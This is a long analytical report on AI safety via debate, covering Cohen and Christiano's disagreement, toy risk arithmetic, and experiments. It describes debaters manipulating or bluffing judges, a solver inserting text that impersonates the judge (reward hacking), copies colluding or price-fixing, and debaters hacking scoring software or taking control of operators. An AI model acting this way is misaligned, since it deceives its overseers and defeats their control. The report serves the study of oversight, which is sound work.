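In *The “AI Debate” Debate*, Cohen begins with a single chatbot that would try to take control of what the operator types if it planned far enough ahead. He grants that an adversary may make it harder to trick the operator. But if both debaters are pushing the operator in dangerous directions, he thinks the operator is not much less likely to end up trusting one of them than to trust the single chatbot. He compares the debaters to two equally good basketball players who shoot at the same hoop from opposite ends of the three-point line. Each wants to score first, and scoring stands for taking over the world. Every time they shoot, the balls are supposed to collide above the hoop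 and bounce away. Cohen would bet that one of them eventually scores, provided the shot is not too difficult.

Christiano's reply in the same discussion emphasizes how good the honest side is. He sees the purpose of debate as getting honest answers that are "competitive with a potential malicious agent" and using them to stop that agent from causing trouble. If the honest answers are much weaker, the operator is back to supervising a far smarter system directly. Christiano believes that training also depends on honest debaters keeping up, because they guide it. If they cannot, the system in training will, at least in the limit, settle on a strategy that kills the operator. Cohen answered that he had less faith in the opponent. It seemed "critically dangerous" to him to run a debate between two systems that would both kill him if they could get away with it.

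Much of the disagreement comes from Christiano picturing a debate between an attacker and an honest debater of about the same ability, while Cohen pictures one between two attackers.

### A simple model of blocking

Some arithmetic helps to compare these pictures. The model below is an illustration invented for this report, and its inputs are guesses.

Let s be the chance that a lone system succeeds in manipulating the operator during one conversation. Let b be the chance that an opponent blocks an attempt that would otherwise have worked. If only one debater attacks, the risk to the operator is

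s(1 − b)

which can never exceed s. If both attack, and their attempts succeed or fail independently, the operator is safe only if both fail, so the risk is

1 − (1 − s(1 − b))²

The table gives the risk for a moderately persuasive system (s = 0.2) and a very persuasive one (s = 0.9).

| Chance of blocking (b) | s = 0.2, one attacks | s = 0.2, both attack | s = 0.9, one attacks | s = 0.9, both attack |
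|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

A debate in which neither debater blocks the other is more dangerous than a lone system, because the operator faces two manipulation attempts instead of one. If each debater blocks half of the other's attempts, the risk at s = 0.2 is 0.19, almost the same as the 0.2 from a lone system. This is roughly the situation Cohen describes. If each blocks nine attempts in ten, the risk falls to about 0.04, a fifth of the lone system's, which is closer to what Irving and colleagues hope for.

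The break-even point, where two attackers are as dangerous as one system alone, is b = √(1 − s) / (1 + √(1 − s)). For s = 0.2 it is about 0.47, and for s = 0.9 about 0.24. It never rises above one half, so under these assumptions an opponent that blocks more than half of all attempts always lowers the risk. The break-even point is lower for the more persuasive system because a second attacker adds little risk when the first nearly always succeeds, but with s = 0.9 the operator still loses control nine times in ten at that point.

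With the basketball comparison, Cohen makes a stronger claim, that somebody scoring is more likely than not. In a single debate, this requires each attempt to have more than about a 29% chance of getting through. At s = 0.2 that is impossible, even without blocking. At s = 0.9 it holds unless each debater blocks more than about two thirds of the other's attempts. But basketball players keep shooting until someone scores. If each round has a 5% chance of producing a basket, a basket is more likely than not after 14 rounds.

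Assuming independence can make the estimated risk too high or too low. If the operator is tired, for example, both attempts become more likely to succeed in the same debate, so a second attacker adds less risk than the formula suggests. But a debater that uses words to manipulate the operator has fewer left for warnings. Suppose this lowers b from 0.6 to 0.4. At s = 0.2, the risk is 0.08 with one attacker but about 0.23 with two, which is higher than with no opponent.

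The model also treats the number of attempts as fixed, although an opponent may discourage some of them. If the opponent blocks half the attempts of a very persuasive debater, that debater's success rate falls from 90% to 45%. Under the decision rule for when to manipulate, this is too low to justify the risk in an even debate where a failed attempt means losing, but a debater that is losing anyway would still try.

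None of these works measures s. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites experiments in which AI models persuaded people more effectively than political consultants and people with an incentive to persuade. These experiments don't supply a value for s, because changing a political opinion differs from getting a trained operator to run a program. They do suggest something about b, however. In one set of large experiments, the models were persuasive mainly because of the amount of factual material in their messages, not because they tailored the messages to the individual. An opponent can easily denounce a false statement, but has a harder time countering a series of mostly accurate facts that lead the operator toward a dangerous decision.

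### Whether one debater attacks or both

Recent training experiments provide evidence about which of the two formulas applies. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The judge in these experiments was a weaker model that was not updated during training. In one version, the model wrote a solution for the judge. In another, the same model also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and received the share of the reward that the solver did not.

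Without a critic, the solver learned to insert remarks into its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. With a critic and the ordinary judge, the behaviour did not appear. This is the best evidence for Irving and colleagues' argument, since an opponent trained only to win kept the solver from a crude form of manipulation. However, the solver was misleading the judge, not altering the record of verdicts, and Kenton and colleagues don't know how the critic prevented this.

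In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead to manipulation of the judge unless designers restrict the players. They also tried instructing the critic to act as an honest broker, confirming correct solutions and objecting only to serious flaws. It eventually became as combative and nitpicking as a critic told to make the best case against the solution, because that style earned the reward.

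This supports Cohen's assumption that the operator will face two debaters who are both trying to win the verdict. Christiano's debate needs one of them to argue honestly, and a designer cannot get that just by asking. The reward can also push a debater toward correct answers. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, it gradually stopped doing so because correct solutions won more often. The debaters' behavior depended less on their instructions than on what won most easily.

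The experiments also show how hard it is to meet Christiano's requirement that the honest side be competitive. Kenton and colleagues rewarded one critic for persuading the judge of the truth, whichever side the truth was on. The model could recognize the truth, since a version trained to label solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately, but it improved only slowly at persuading the judge. Critics that did not train alongside the solver gave no benefit in preliminary tests. Apparently, an opponent has to keep learning as the attacker learns, and an honest opponent also has to give up the arguments that win most easily.

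Cohen suggested to Christiano that developers could stay safe from an AI system without such an opponent if they controlled the system carefully enough in the laboratory. Christiano doubted that holding back the stronger system would be stable, and thought a competitive overseer was the only appealing way to get stability. If he is right, the training results are discouraging, because a strong opponent is much easier to produce than one that is also honest.

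### What it takes to block an attempt

For a warning to work, the opponent has to recognize the manipulation, have a reason to object to it, and get the operator to act on the objection. If each of these happens 80% of the time, b is about 0.51, which is barely enough to make two attackers less dangerous than a lone system.

In self-play both debaters are copies of one model. The opponent is as capable as the attacker and so should not be outclassed, but copies may fail to notice the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both answer a question wrongly, they agree on the wrong answer more often if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. The correlation was also higher between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar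 as their abilities improve. People would then rely more on AI oversight while the overseers became more likely to miss the same errors as the models they oversee.

Shared blind spots do more damage than the average value of b suggests. Suppose that both copies fail to recognize the same tenth of tricks as manipulation, so that b is zero for those, and that the opponent blocks 95% of the rest. The average value of b is then about 0.86. But training reinforces whatever wins, and the tricks that win are the ones the opponent misses, so over time the debaters would use the unrecognized tricks more and more.

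Using different models as debaters would help somewhat. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared how 15 openly available models from five families judged the same claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but did not reduce the blind spot. Replacing one copy with another company's model may also lose the equal ability that self-play provides, and the weaker debater would then protect the operator poorly against the stronger one.

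Copies may catch deliberate manipulation better than these results imply. The studies measured mistakes, where neither model knows the right answer. A debater that plans to get the operator to run a harmful program knows what it is doing, and a copy with the same knowledge can probably work out the plan. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that language models often leave errors in their own output uncorrected but correct the same kind of error in someone else's text. The average blind spot for a model's own errors was 64.5%. A copy reads its opponent's statements as someone else's text, so it has a better chance than the speaker of noticing what is wrong with them. Shared blind spots are probably most dangerous for manipulation that nobody planned, such as a phrase that training reinforced because it happened to make operators less careful.

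An opponent that recognizes manipulation may still gain nothing by mentioning it. Holland and colleagues showed that a debater can pass unrelated information to the judge by slightly shading the probabilities it reports. An opponent that objected to a report within the judge's tolerance would lose the debate, so even a perfectly observant one keeps quiet. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent point out discrepancies that persist across several rounds. This gives the judge more work and reduces the room for shading without eliminating it. The operator's instructions can do something similar in the 2018 game. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the other debater exposes, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question.

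For an opponent to protect the operator, the operator also has to listen. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI-written debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding its case with an extra reason or presenting flawed logic as sound. On average, the tricks moved verdicts toward the side using them by 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was accusing the real culprit or an innocent suspect.

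This result is limited evidence about opponents, because Liu and colleagues wrote the manipulative speeches into existing debates and left the other side's speeches unchanged. The opponent therefore never reacted to the manipulation, let alone exposed it. The responses of the 88 participants who later identified the manipulative side (about 30% of those shown a manipulated debate) come closer to testing exposure. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so recognizing manipulation seems to have cancelled its advantage without penalizing the debater. If so, a debater caught manipulating would be no worse off than one that argued normally, whereas Irving and colleagues expect it to lose. But Liu and colleagues paid participants extra for naming the right culprit, not for punishing manipulation. They also asked about manipulation only after the verdict, so some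 participants may have called a side manipulative because they had already decided against it.

An opponent can even make the operator less careful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics with five pairs of strong and weak language models on programming and logic problems. The critic helped the weaker model judge an answer only if the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs where the critic did not help, the judge was much less likely to verify the answer itself after seeing the critic's objections, and it summarized them as testimony instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the judges were models. But if human operators also check less when an opponent is present, s rises. An increase from 0.2 to 0.35 would more than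 cancel the benefit of blocking 40% of attempts, even with only one attacker.

### How small risks add up

A risk that looks negligible in one debate may become significant over a whole training run. If each debate carries a 0.1% chance that a debater takes control of the operator, and the debates are independent, the chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 debates is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the total below 1%, the risk per debate must be no more than about one in 100,000.

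This would be hard to achieve by blocking alone. Suppose a lone system's attacks would succeed 20% of the time. If a debater attacks in every debate, the opponent must block all but one in 20,000 of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. If a debater attacks in only one debate in a thousand, blocking 95% of them is enough. The safety of a long run depends heavily on debaters rarely attacking, but if they rarely attack, opponents get little practice at blocking. Irving and colleagues worried about this dichotomy.

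Independence is again a simplification. The 0.1% might reflect uncertainty about whether a certain trick works at all, and if it doesn't, repeating it a thousand times adds no risk. It might also mean that one operator in a thousand is unusually easy to manipulate, in which case the total risk depends on how many different operators take part, not on the number of debates. The risk could also grow faster than calculated, because training reinforces partial successes and later attempts may be better than early ones.

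How much this matters depends on whether developers can correct a failure afterwards. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, argues that debate could produce sufficiently aligned systems in low-stakes contexts, where developers can tolerate individual mistakes because further training corrects them. The argument also requires guarantees about exploration, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input. Further training can correct a manipulated verdict about a mathematics problem, but if a debater manipulates the operator into handing over control of the training computers, nobody may be left to make the correction.

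### When both answers are dangerous

Following the winning answer may also harm an operator who hasn't been manipulated. Suppose a company's network is under attack and the operator asks how to stop it. Alice proposes giving a program control of every server, and Bob proposes giving the same control to a different program. The operator may correctly judge that Bob's plan is better and still lose control of the network by carrying it out.

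A verdict only ranks the answers. If the rules force the operator to name a winner and both answers are dangerous, the winning answer is dangerous even if the operator judges well. Irving and colleagues explain how an opponent could help when only one answer is bad. If Bob constructs a long answer that would have harmful consequences, Alice can warn the operator about it while most of the text stays hidden. But her warning doesn't help if her own answer is just as harmful.

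Suppose each debater's answer has a 10% chance of being dangerous and the operator always recognizes the safer of the two. If the answers are independent, both are dangerous only 1% of the time, so the opponent reduces the risk tenfold. But copies of the same model will often give similar answers, and the 2018 rules allow them to give identical ones. If the answers are always identical, the risk is still 10%. And if users skip the debate once training is over, an opponent protects them only through habits the model learned from debating it during training.

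The obvious remedy is to let the operator reject both answers. The operator then has to decide which answer is better and whether it is safe to act on. The second decision requires judging an answer on its own, and people turn to debate because they find that hard.

Letting the operator reject both answers also requires a rule for the reward when that happens. If the debaters split it equally, a debater with a 5% chance of winning can raise its expected share to 50% by persuading the operator that both answers are dangerous. If both debaters lose, the game is no longer zero-sum, and both benefit from preventing a rejection, so they may collude. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary experiments, and the results were no better than without a critic.

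The 2018 rule that lets a debater win by defending an admission of ignorance suggests a way around this. A debater could similarly answer that no available plan is safe and argue for that. The operator would still name one winner, and the game would stay zero-sum. In the network example, Bob would gain by defending inaction instead of proposing a second dangerous program. As with admissions of ignorance, accepting such answers too readily would make the debate useless, because debaters would always recommend doing nothing. If both copies have the same reason to want the plan carried out, they may both choose not to object.

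### False accusations

If exposing manipulation wins debates, a debater can also gain by falsely accusing its opponent of manipulation. A participant in a 2019 online discussion of another of Cohen's proposals, in which the operator works in a sealed room, described a debater that is about to lose and tells the operator that its opponent is attempting a "mind hack", and that reading even one more statement from the opponent would be dangerous. The operator can ask the accuser to explain, but the explanation may also be manipulative. If the operator asks the opponent to respond, they have to read another statement from it, which the accuser warned against.

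A warning may be weak evidence of manipulation even if opponents nearly always warn the operator when manipulation occurs. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of debaters manipulate the operator, and that their opponents warn about it 90% of the time. Suppose also that opponents of innocent debaters give false warnings 30% of the time. Of 1,000 debaters, the 50 manipulators draw 45 true warnings and the other 950 draw 285 false ones. Only about 14% of the 330 warnings the operator hears are true.

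A 14% chance of manipulation is still nearly three times the 5% that the operator would have assumed without a warning, and it is ample reason to stop reading if manipulation could mean losing control of a laboratory. False accusations therefore appeal to a losing debater, because an operator who knows that most warnings are false may still find it too risky to ignore one. If false warnings came only 1% of the time, about 83% of warnings would be true. Designers therefore gain a lot by penalizing false accusations, provided the penalty does not deter honest debaters from making true ones.

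Kenton and colleagues observed something similar when they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The critic came to rely on bluffing. It routinely invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the problem, using bold type and capital letters for emphasis, and this easily swayed the judge. When the solver could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, although the solver also used capital letters and accusations. A simple program could catch an invented quotation by searching the transcript for it, but it could not determine whether a genuine quotation was part of a plan to manipulate the operator.

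A right of reply helps only if the reply is safe to read. For cases where it might not be, Cohen proposed in 2019 that the operator stop reading the accused debater and flip coins to decide the winner, giving the accuser a 25% chance of winning. This discourages a debater from making an accusation if it would otherwise have a better than 25% chance. But the other participant pointed out that the accused then wins 75% of the time. A debater in an even contest would do better to attempt manipulation and get caught than to argue honestly.

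No fixed odds of the accuser winning can discourage both false accusations and manipulation. If the accuser wins more than half the time, a debater in an even contest gains by accusing an innocent opponent. If the accuser wins less than half the time, the same debater gains by manipulating the operator and waiting to be accused. At exactly one half, a manipulator loses nothing by being caught, and a debater that is losing the argument benefits from either tactic. The operator therefore has to find out, at least some of the time, whether the accusation is true.

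Cohen also suggested requiring the accuser to show what is wrong with the opponent's statements, instead of asking the operator to stop listening. The operator would punish the opponent if the accusation held up. This works if manipulation is easier to expose than to carry out, much as debate in general relies on lies being easier to refute than to tell. The other participant objected that this assumption rules out, without argument, a whole class of attacks. Some software has a flaw that lets a message take over the computer as soon as the computer reads it, and no later message can undo the damage. If human minds have any comparable weakness, the accuser's explanation would come too late. Cohen said he had little to add, and wondered whether Christiano was more confident in the assumption than he was.

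## Keeping the debaters' interests opposed

A debater has a reason to expose an opponent's trick only if doing so benefits the debater. In the zero-sum game proposed in 2018, it does whenever the exposure loses the opponent votes. In a July 2020 forum post, the AI safety researcher Vojta Kovařík argued that debate depends on this zero-sum condition and that several apparent improvements would break it. Later designs have kept the condition. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a debate protocol as one that sets up a two-player zero-sum game.

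### What changes when both debaters can lose

Kovařík imagines a debater who notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Whether the debater points out the flaw depends on what happens under the rules when the judge is confused.

Kovařík gives only those two figures, so the exact figures below were added here as an illustration. Suppose a debater knows of a fatal flaw. If it stays silent, it wins 50% of the time. If it points out the flaw, it wins 49.5% of the time, loses 40.5% of the time and confuses the judge the remaining 10% of the time. If confusion counts as a draw worth half a win, pointing out the flaw is worth 54.5%, so the debater speaks. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, pointing out the flaw is worth only 49.5%, so the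 debater stays silent.

To generalize the example, let c be the chance that explaining a flaw confuses the judge, and g the amount by which the flaw raises an even debater's chance of winning when the judge is not confused. If confusion leads to a draw, worth half a win, mentioning the flaw raises the debater's expected score by (1 − c)g, which is positive however confusing the explanation is. If confusion makes both debaters lose, mentioning the flaw raises the expected score only when g exceeds c/(2(1 − c)), which is about 6 percentage points for a 10% chance of confusion and 21 points for a 30% chance. Under this second rule, the harder a flaw is to explain, the more a debater must stand to gain before mentioning it, and these are the flaws that people are least likely to find for themselves.

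A fair draw doesn't make debaters disclose everything. A debater with an 80% chance of winning has a lead to protect, so if pointing out a flaw carries a 10% risk of confusion, it would stay silent about a flaw worth less than about 3 percentage points. It stays silent because speaking would help its opponent, since in a zero-sum game silence can't be better for both debaters.

Kovařík warns that debate rules penalizing both debaters for an inconclusive discussion, or rewarding both for good proposals, make them weigh exposing a flaw against preserving the total reward they share. Similar rules might well improve an ordinary meeting. He suggests imagining the debaters as greedy, extremely clever people and looking for conflicts of interest. Some rules give the debaters a shared interest deliberately, such as making both lose if the door of the operator's room opens, but these rules still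 need the same check.

Designers can discourage confusing arguments while keeping the game zero-sum. Irving and colleagues point out that if only winning counts, a losing debater has reason to gamble, much as a Go player who is behind starts a large fight. They suggest that the judge could instead give Alice a score from −1 to 1 and Bob the negative of that score. A debater would then have no reason to take a gamble that lowers its average score, but the judge would have to choose a score rather than just pick a winner.

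### Three problems, and where an opponent helps

In the comments under the post, Kovařík divides the work of making debate safe into three problems:

- The debaters act only through words, and each wants nothing except that the human choose it as the winner.
- They do not jointly mislead the human, for instance into rewarding both of them. If one could brainwash the human, the other is able and willing to prevent it.
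- They convince the human only of safe and useful things.

Kovařík accepts relying on an opponent to guard against joint deception and unsafe answers, but thinks developers have already made a mistake if they need one to limit a debater to verbal argument. A commenter had imagined one system using its memory chips to send phone signals that crash a plane into the reward button, while the other sends radio noise to block them. Kovařík answered that a single powerful system poses the same danger, so developers have to deal with it before they add a debate, by confining the system, ensuring that it isn't motivated to do such things, or using one that can't. Another reason to agree with him is that if the debaters fight over the machinery, the better saboteur wins, and the verdict is not evidence about the question being debated.

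Irving and colleagues rely on the opponent more than this, since they expect Bob to report it if Alice attacks the software. The commenter doubted that Kovařík's remedies would leave a very useful system. If the box is perfectly sealed, nobody can hear the debate, and a system too weak to be dangerous may not be able to do much.

Kovařík classified Cohen's objection in *The “AI Debate” Debate* mainly as joint deception and brainwashing. That classification fits when a debater persuades the operator to run a program. But once the program is running, the debater is acting through it as well as through words, and an opponent limited to words may be unable to stop it.

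Kovařík would restrict debate to questions that people judge well, to keep the answers safe and useful. He is fairly confident about mathematical proofs and unsure about ways of curing cancer. He distrusts his own judgement on how to decide the future of the universe and on choosing his own vacation, which has been the standard example of a debate since 2018.

### How opposed debaters can come to want the same thing

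Designers may themselves give the debaters a common interest. Irving and colleagues consider rewarding both debaters when both are honest, because training systems to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They reject the idea because the designers have no prior definition of honesty to reward, so the debaters could collude on lies that sound consistent.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2026) makes the best case for cooperation. Two strong models that disagreed about expert-level exam questions worked together to find the point their disagreement depended on. Each could keep its answer or adopt the other's, and a weaker model then judged. The judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. But in the standard debate, the models had to defend their original answers to the end, which the 2018 rules don't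 require, so at least one was always defending a wrong answer.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that dishonest models would defeat debate and cooperation about equally. But their own analysis suggests that cooperation would fare worse. It assumes that the judge almost always accepts an answer that both models agree on, so two models that agreed on a lie would almost always get it accepted. In a zero-sum debate, either model could win by breaking the agreement.

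A debater might also change the game itself. Irving and colleagues describe an Alice capable enough to hack the software so that both debaters win forever. They expect Bob to report this, but whether Bob would do so depends on how many debates Bob cares about. Suppose Bob counts the next 100 and would normally win half. Reporting Alice wins Bob the present debate and about half of the other 99, or 50.5 in all. If the hack works, Bob wins all 100. If a failed hack leaves Bob's usual chances unchanged, keeping quiet is better whenever the hack has more than a 1% chance of working. A Bob that counts only the present debate would report Alice unless the hack were certain to work.

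The debaters' rewards have to be opposed in the computer that delivers them as well as in the written rules. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge voted eight times on each solution. Apart from penalties for length and format, the solver's reward was r, the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. A system that stores only r can't record a win for both, although someone could still alter the code that turns r into two rewards.

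The two debaters may also learn different proxies for winning. In training, the human chooses a winner by pressing a button, so a debater could learn to care about the finger approaching the button, the button moving, or the current flowing. In an example from the comments on Kovařík's post, one debater wants as much human DNA as possible near the button, and the other wants no current to flow through the wire. Both can get what they want by unplugging the button and ramming it into the human.

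The commenter thought that debate could work with either stand-in as long as both debaters had the same one, but another of his examples shows that this isn't quite enough. In it, each system wants a high voltage on a wire in its own circuits, and the human can send a one-volt pulse to either wire. The two systems have the same kind of goal, yet both gain by persuading the human to pull out the wires and attach them to a high-voltage supply. Their goals would be truly opposed only if one system wanted a single quantity, such as the voltage on one wire, to be high and the other wanted it to be low.

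Even debaters with exactly opposite goals can cooperate if they hold different beliefs. In Kovařík's example, a person thinks something is chocolate and an enemy thinks it is poison, so both want the person to eat it. In a debate, Alice might be 90% sure a certain program would declare Alice the winner, while Bob is 90% sure it would declare Bob the winner. Each expects to do better than in an even debate, so both urge the operator to run the program. A sensible debater would take its opponent's enthusiasm as a warning, so the danger is greatest if they still disagree after each learns what the other believes.

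Finally, the debaters may both want something besides the verdict. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe and picks evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. They analyse one debater with such a side aim, facing an honest opponent. If both debaters had the same side aim, their interests would be opposed only on the verdict. Suppose that an objection would raise Bob's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, but would spoil an outcome that Bob values at a fifth of a win. Bob would do better to stay silent, because silence is worth 0.7 of a win to him (0.5 + 0.2) and the objection is worth 0.6.

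### What identical copies solve and what they cost

When asked about differences in the debaters' beliefs, Kovařík replied that he had assumed the debaters were copies of each other. That assumption also addresses most differences in what they learned to want. Copies start with the same beliefs and the same proxy for winning, so trouble could arise only if they diverged during the debate, and he did not see how that would happen.

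With current training methods, even two debaters that are the same model can reach different conclusions. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the solver and critic shared a model but received different instructions, and each reasoned privately before writing, so they could disagree about, say, what a program would do. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations from earlier steps. This would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. It would also narrow the differences between the debaters' beliefs, but it might let them coordinate in ways the operator can't follow.

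A known drawback of using copies as debaters is that they share blind spots, which makes them less likely to block each other's tricks. Copies would also share any side aim, and using them doesn't solve the problem of two systems that each aim for a high voltage on their own wire. Copies may also cooperate more easily, because each can predict that the other will reason as it does.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) tested that possibility with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers gave each of nine models a score from 0% to 100% for its similarity to the other player and sampled each decision ten times. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the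 nine always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and had usually switched completely by 60% to 80%.

Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and never above that, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. In their written reasoning, the models mostly discussed their own payoff and rarely the common good. They cooperated because they expected a similar player to make the same choice, so a debater does not have to be altruistic to collude with its copy.

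Kundu and colleagues also prove that if players assume an exact copy will change strategy whenever they do, they can settle only on the strategy that is best when everyone uses it. This is harmless in a symmetric zero-sum game, because two players with the same strategy get half each whatever the strategy is, so copies gain nothing by cooperating. But if a fault in the rules or the software creates an outcome that both prefer, copies can coordinate on it in a way that unrelated systems may not be able to.

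### Experiments with opposed and partly shared rewards

The experiments by Kenton and colleagues come closest to debate training, and their combative critic did not soften its criticism of its copy. This is good evidence that shared weights alone do not produce collusion when rewards are opposed. It is weaker evidence about systems that plan across many debates or can access the scoring software, because these models only exchanged short texts about mathematics problems.

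A much broader comparison suggests that the payoffs matter more than any general tendency to cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, recorded almost 827,000 decisions by 25 models across 38 games. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, the models roughly followed the strategy recommended by game theory. Their competitiveness scores in auctions and similar contests all fell between 0.28 and 0.38.

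Where the players had some interests in common, the models differed widely. In prisoner's dilemma games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. From older to newer versions, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across OpenAI's small models but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across several generations of Google's models. A developer who replaces the debaters with a newer model therefore can't assume it will treat a shared interest as the old one did.

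Rivals can exploit a shared interest, as sellers in an auction do when they compete for buyers but collude to keep prices high. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* reports on games in which language models played the sellers and another model, o3, rated the logs for illegal conduct. The share of games rated at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% with Grok 3 Beta to 75% with Grok 4. In one game, Grok 4 drew up a rotation scheme, directed the other sellers' prices and told one of them to sit out. The ratings are rough because they come from a model, but Grok 4's behaviour in that game was fairly clearly collusive. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) is a theoretical study of how two rival sellers can end up colluding when both leave their pricing to the same pre-trained model.

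Adding players can make collusion possible even in a purely competitive game. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) used a four-player bluffing game in which players lay cards face down and may challenge one another's claims. They offered models a secret message channel or a secret strategic hint to share with one partner, and told them these were unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted both at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused, but often accepted when the offer didn't mention the unfairness. Claude then accepted the channel every time and the hint about half the time.

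In the games that followed, which only four small models played, partners coordinated against the other players and created lasting gaps in the scores. Two debaters have no third player to exploit like this. But Irving and colleagues also describe a version of debate in which a new pair of agents plays its own zero-sum game at each step. An Alice from one step and a Bob from another could in principle help each other at their opponents' expense.

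Restoring the right incentives may not undo existing collusion. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, had pairs of agents check each other's code reviews. A rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but the logs were always too long for the 200-character message channel. Agents were rewarded for correct verdicts, and because the work was usually sound, accepting it without the log usually earned the reward. Cahyono let pairs of three models learn to break the rule together, then restarted each pair's saved history under different conditions.

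Even after being told that the rewards had stopped, the pairs broke the rule together in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes, depending on the model. An unexplained penalty made no significant difference. When a fresh agent replaced one partner, it obeyed the rule at first, but if the rewards continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 43 of 60 runs. Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion, as did enlarging the channel enough for complete logs to pass through. With the larger channel, the agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

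These agents were not trying to deceive anyone, and they could not accept anything without breaking the rule. Still, debaters that have learned to go easy on each other may keep doing so after designers correct the payoffs. Erasing the memory of earlier debates would remove what the debaters learned from those transcripts, but not a habit that training had built into the model's weights. To remove that habit, the designers would have to retrain the model or return to a version from before the fault.

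Language models may also give in to each other without being rewarded for it. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied pairs of models that discussed a question without a judge. When the two initially disagreed and at least one was right, they often ended without agreeing on the right answer. On a broad knowledge test, this happened 63% of the time with two copies of Qwen3-32B, 62% with two copies of Llama 3.3-70B, and 55% with one of each. On common-sense questions, it happened 80% of the time with the mixed pair and 82% with two copies of Qwen. These figures include pairs that never reached agreement, so they overstate how often a model abandoned a correct answer.

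Merely describing a reward may not correct this tendency. In an experiment reported in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), telling the models that correct answers would be rewarded did not appear to reduce switches from right to wrong answers. Telling two off-the-shelf models to compete therefore gives less assurance of real opposition than training them on opposed rewards, as Kenton and colleagues did.

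## Limiting how far ahead the debaters plan and how much they say

A debater that counted only the next minute's reward would gain little from a program that takes control next week. In *The “AI Debate” Debate*, Cohen asks how farsighted a superintelligent chatbot has to be before it becomes dangerous. He leaves out the second debater and imagines one system that prints a single word or digit on a screen, waits for the operator to type something, and then prints another. The operator can press "enter" without typing anything to let a longer message through. A horizon-N system chooses each word to maximize some function of the operator's next N inputs.

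Each word uses one input, so N also limits how much the system can say within its horizon. A thousand words fill about two pages, and a million would fill roughly ten novels. Cohen is "pretty sure" that a horizon-1 system would never construct an argument that leads to catastrophe. He thinks a system with a horizon of a million would very likely take over the world to control its inputs, and he doesn't rule this out at a thousand. No experiment or calculation supports these intuitions. The figure of a thousand came from thinking about the length of rebuttals in peer review, which Cohen admits isn't a great anchor.

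The verdict in a debate comes after the last word, so a debater must plan ahead to the end of the debate for the verdict to influence its choice of first word. By Cohen's count, a 1,000-word debate needs a planning horizon of about 1,000 steps.

### Lengthening the debate until it is useful

Cohen suggests starting with a very short horizon and slowly increasing it until the system just begins to do useful work. He calls this the tiptoe approach and finds it unsatisfying, though he expects the best safety proposals for very capable AI to include something like it. He would prefer to seal the operator in a room, which would remove the need to choose a horizon.

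The approach works if debates on a topic become useful at a shorter length than they become dangerous. Developers can tell when debates have become useful, but they may learn the dangerous length only by exceeding it. Cohen warns that both lengths may vary greatly between topics, and suspects that a debate about how to stop bad actors from deploying dangerous AI would be particularly risky. For example, debates about tax law might become useful at 200 words and dangerous at 5,000, while debates about computer security might become useful at 2,000 and dangerous at 1,000. No length would then be both useful and safe for security debates, and developers could not learn this from their success with tax law.

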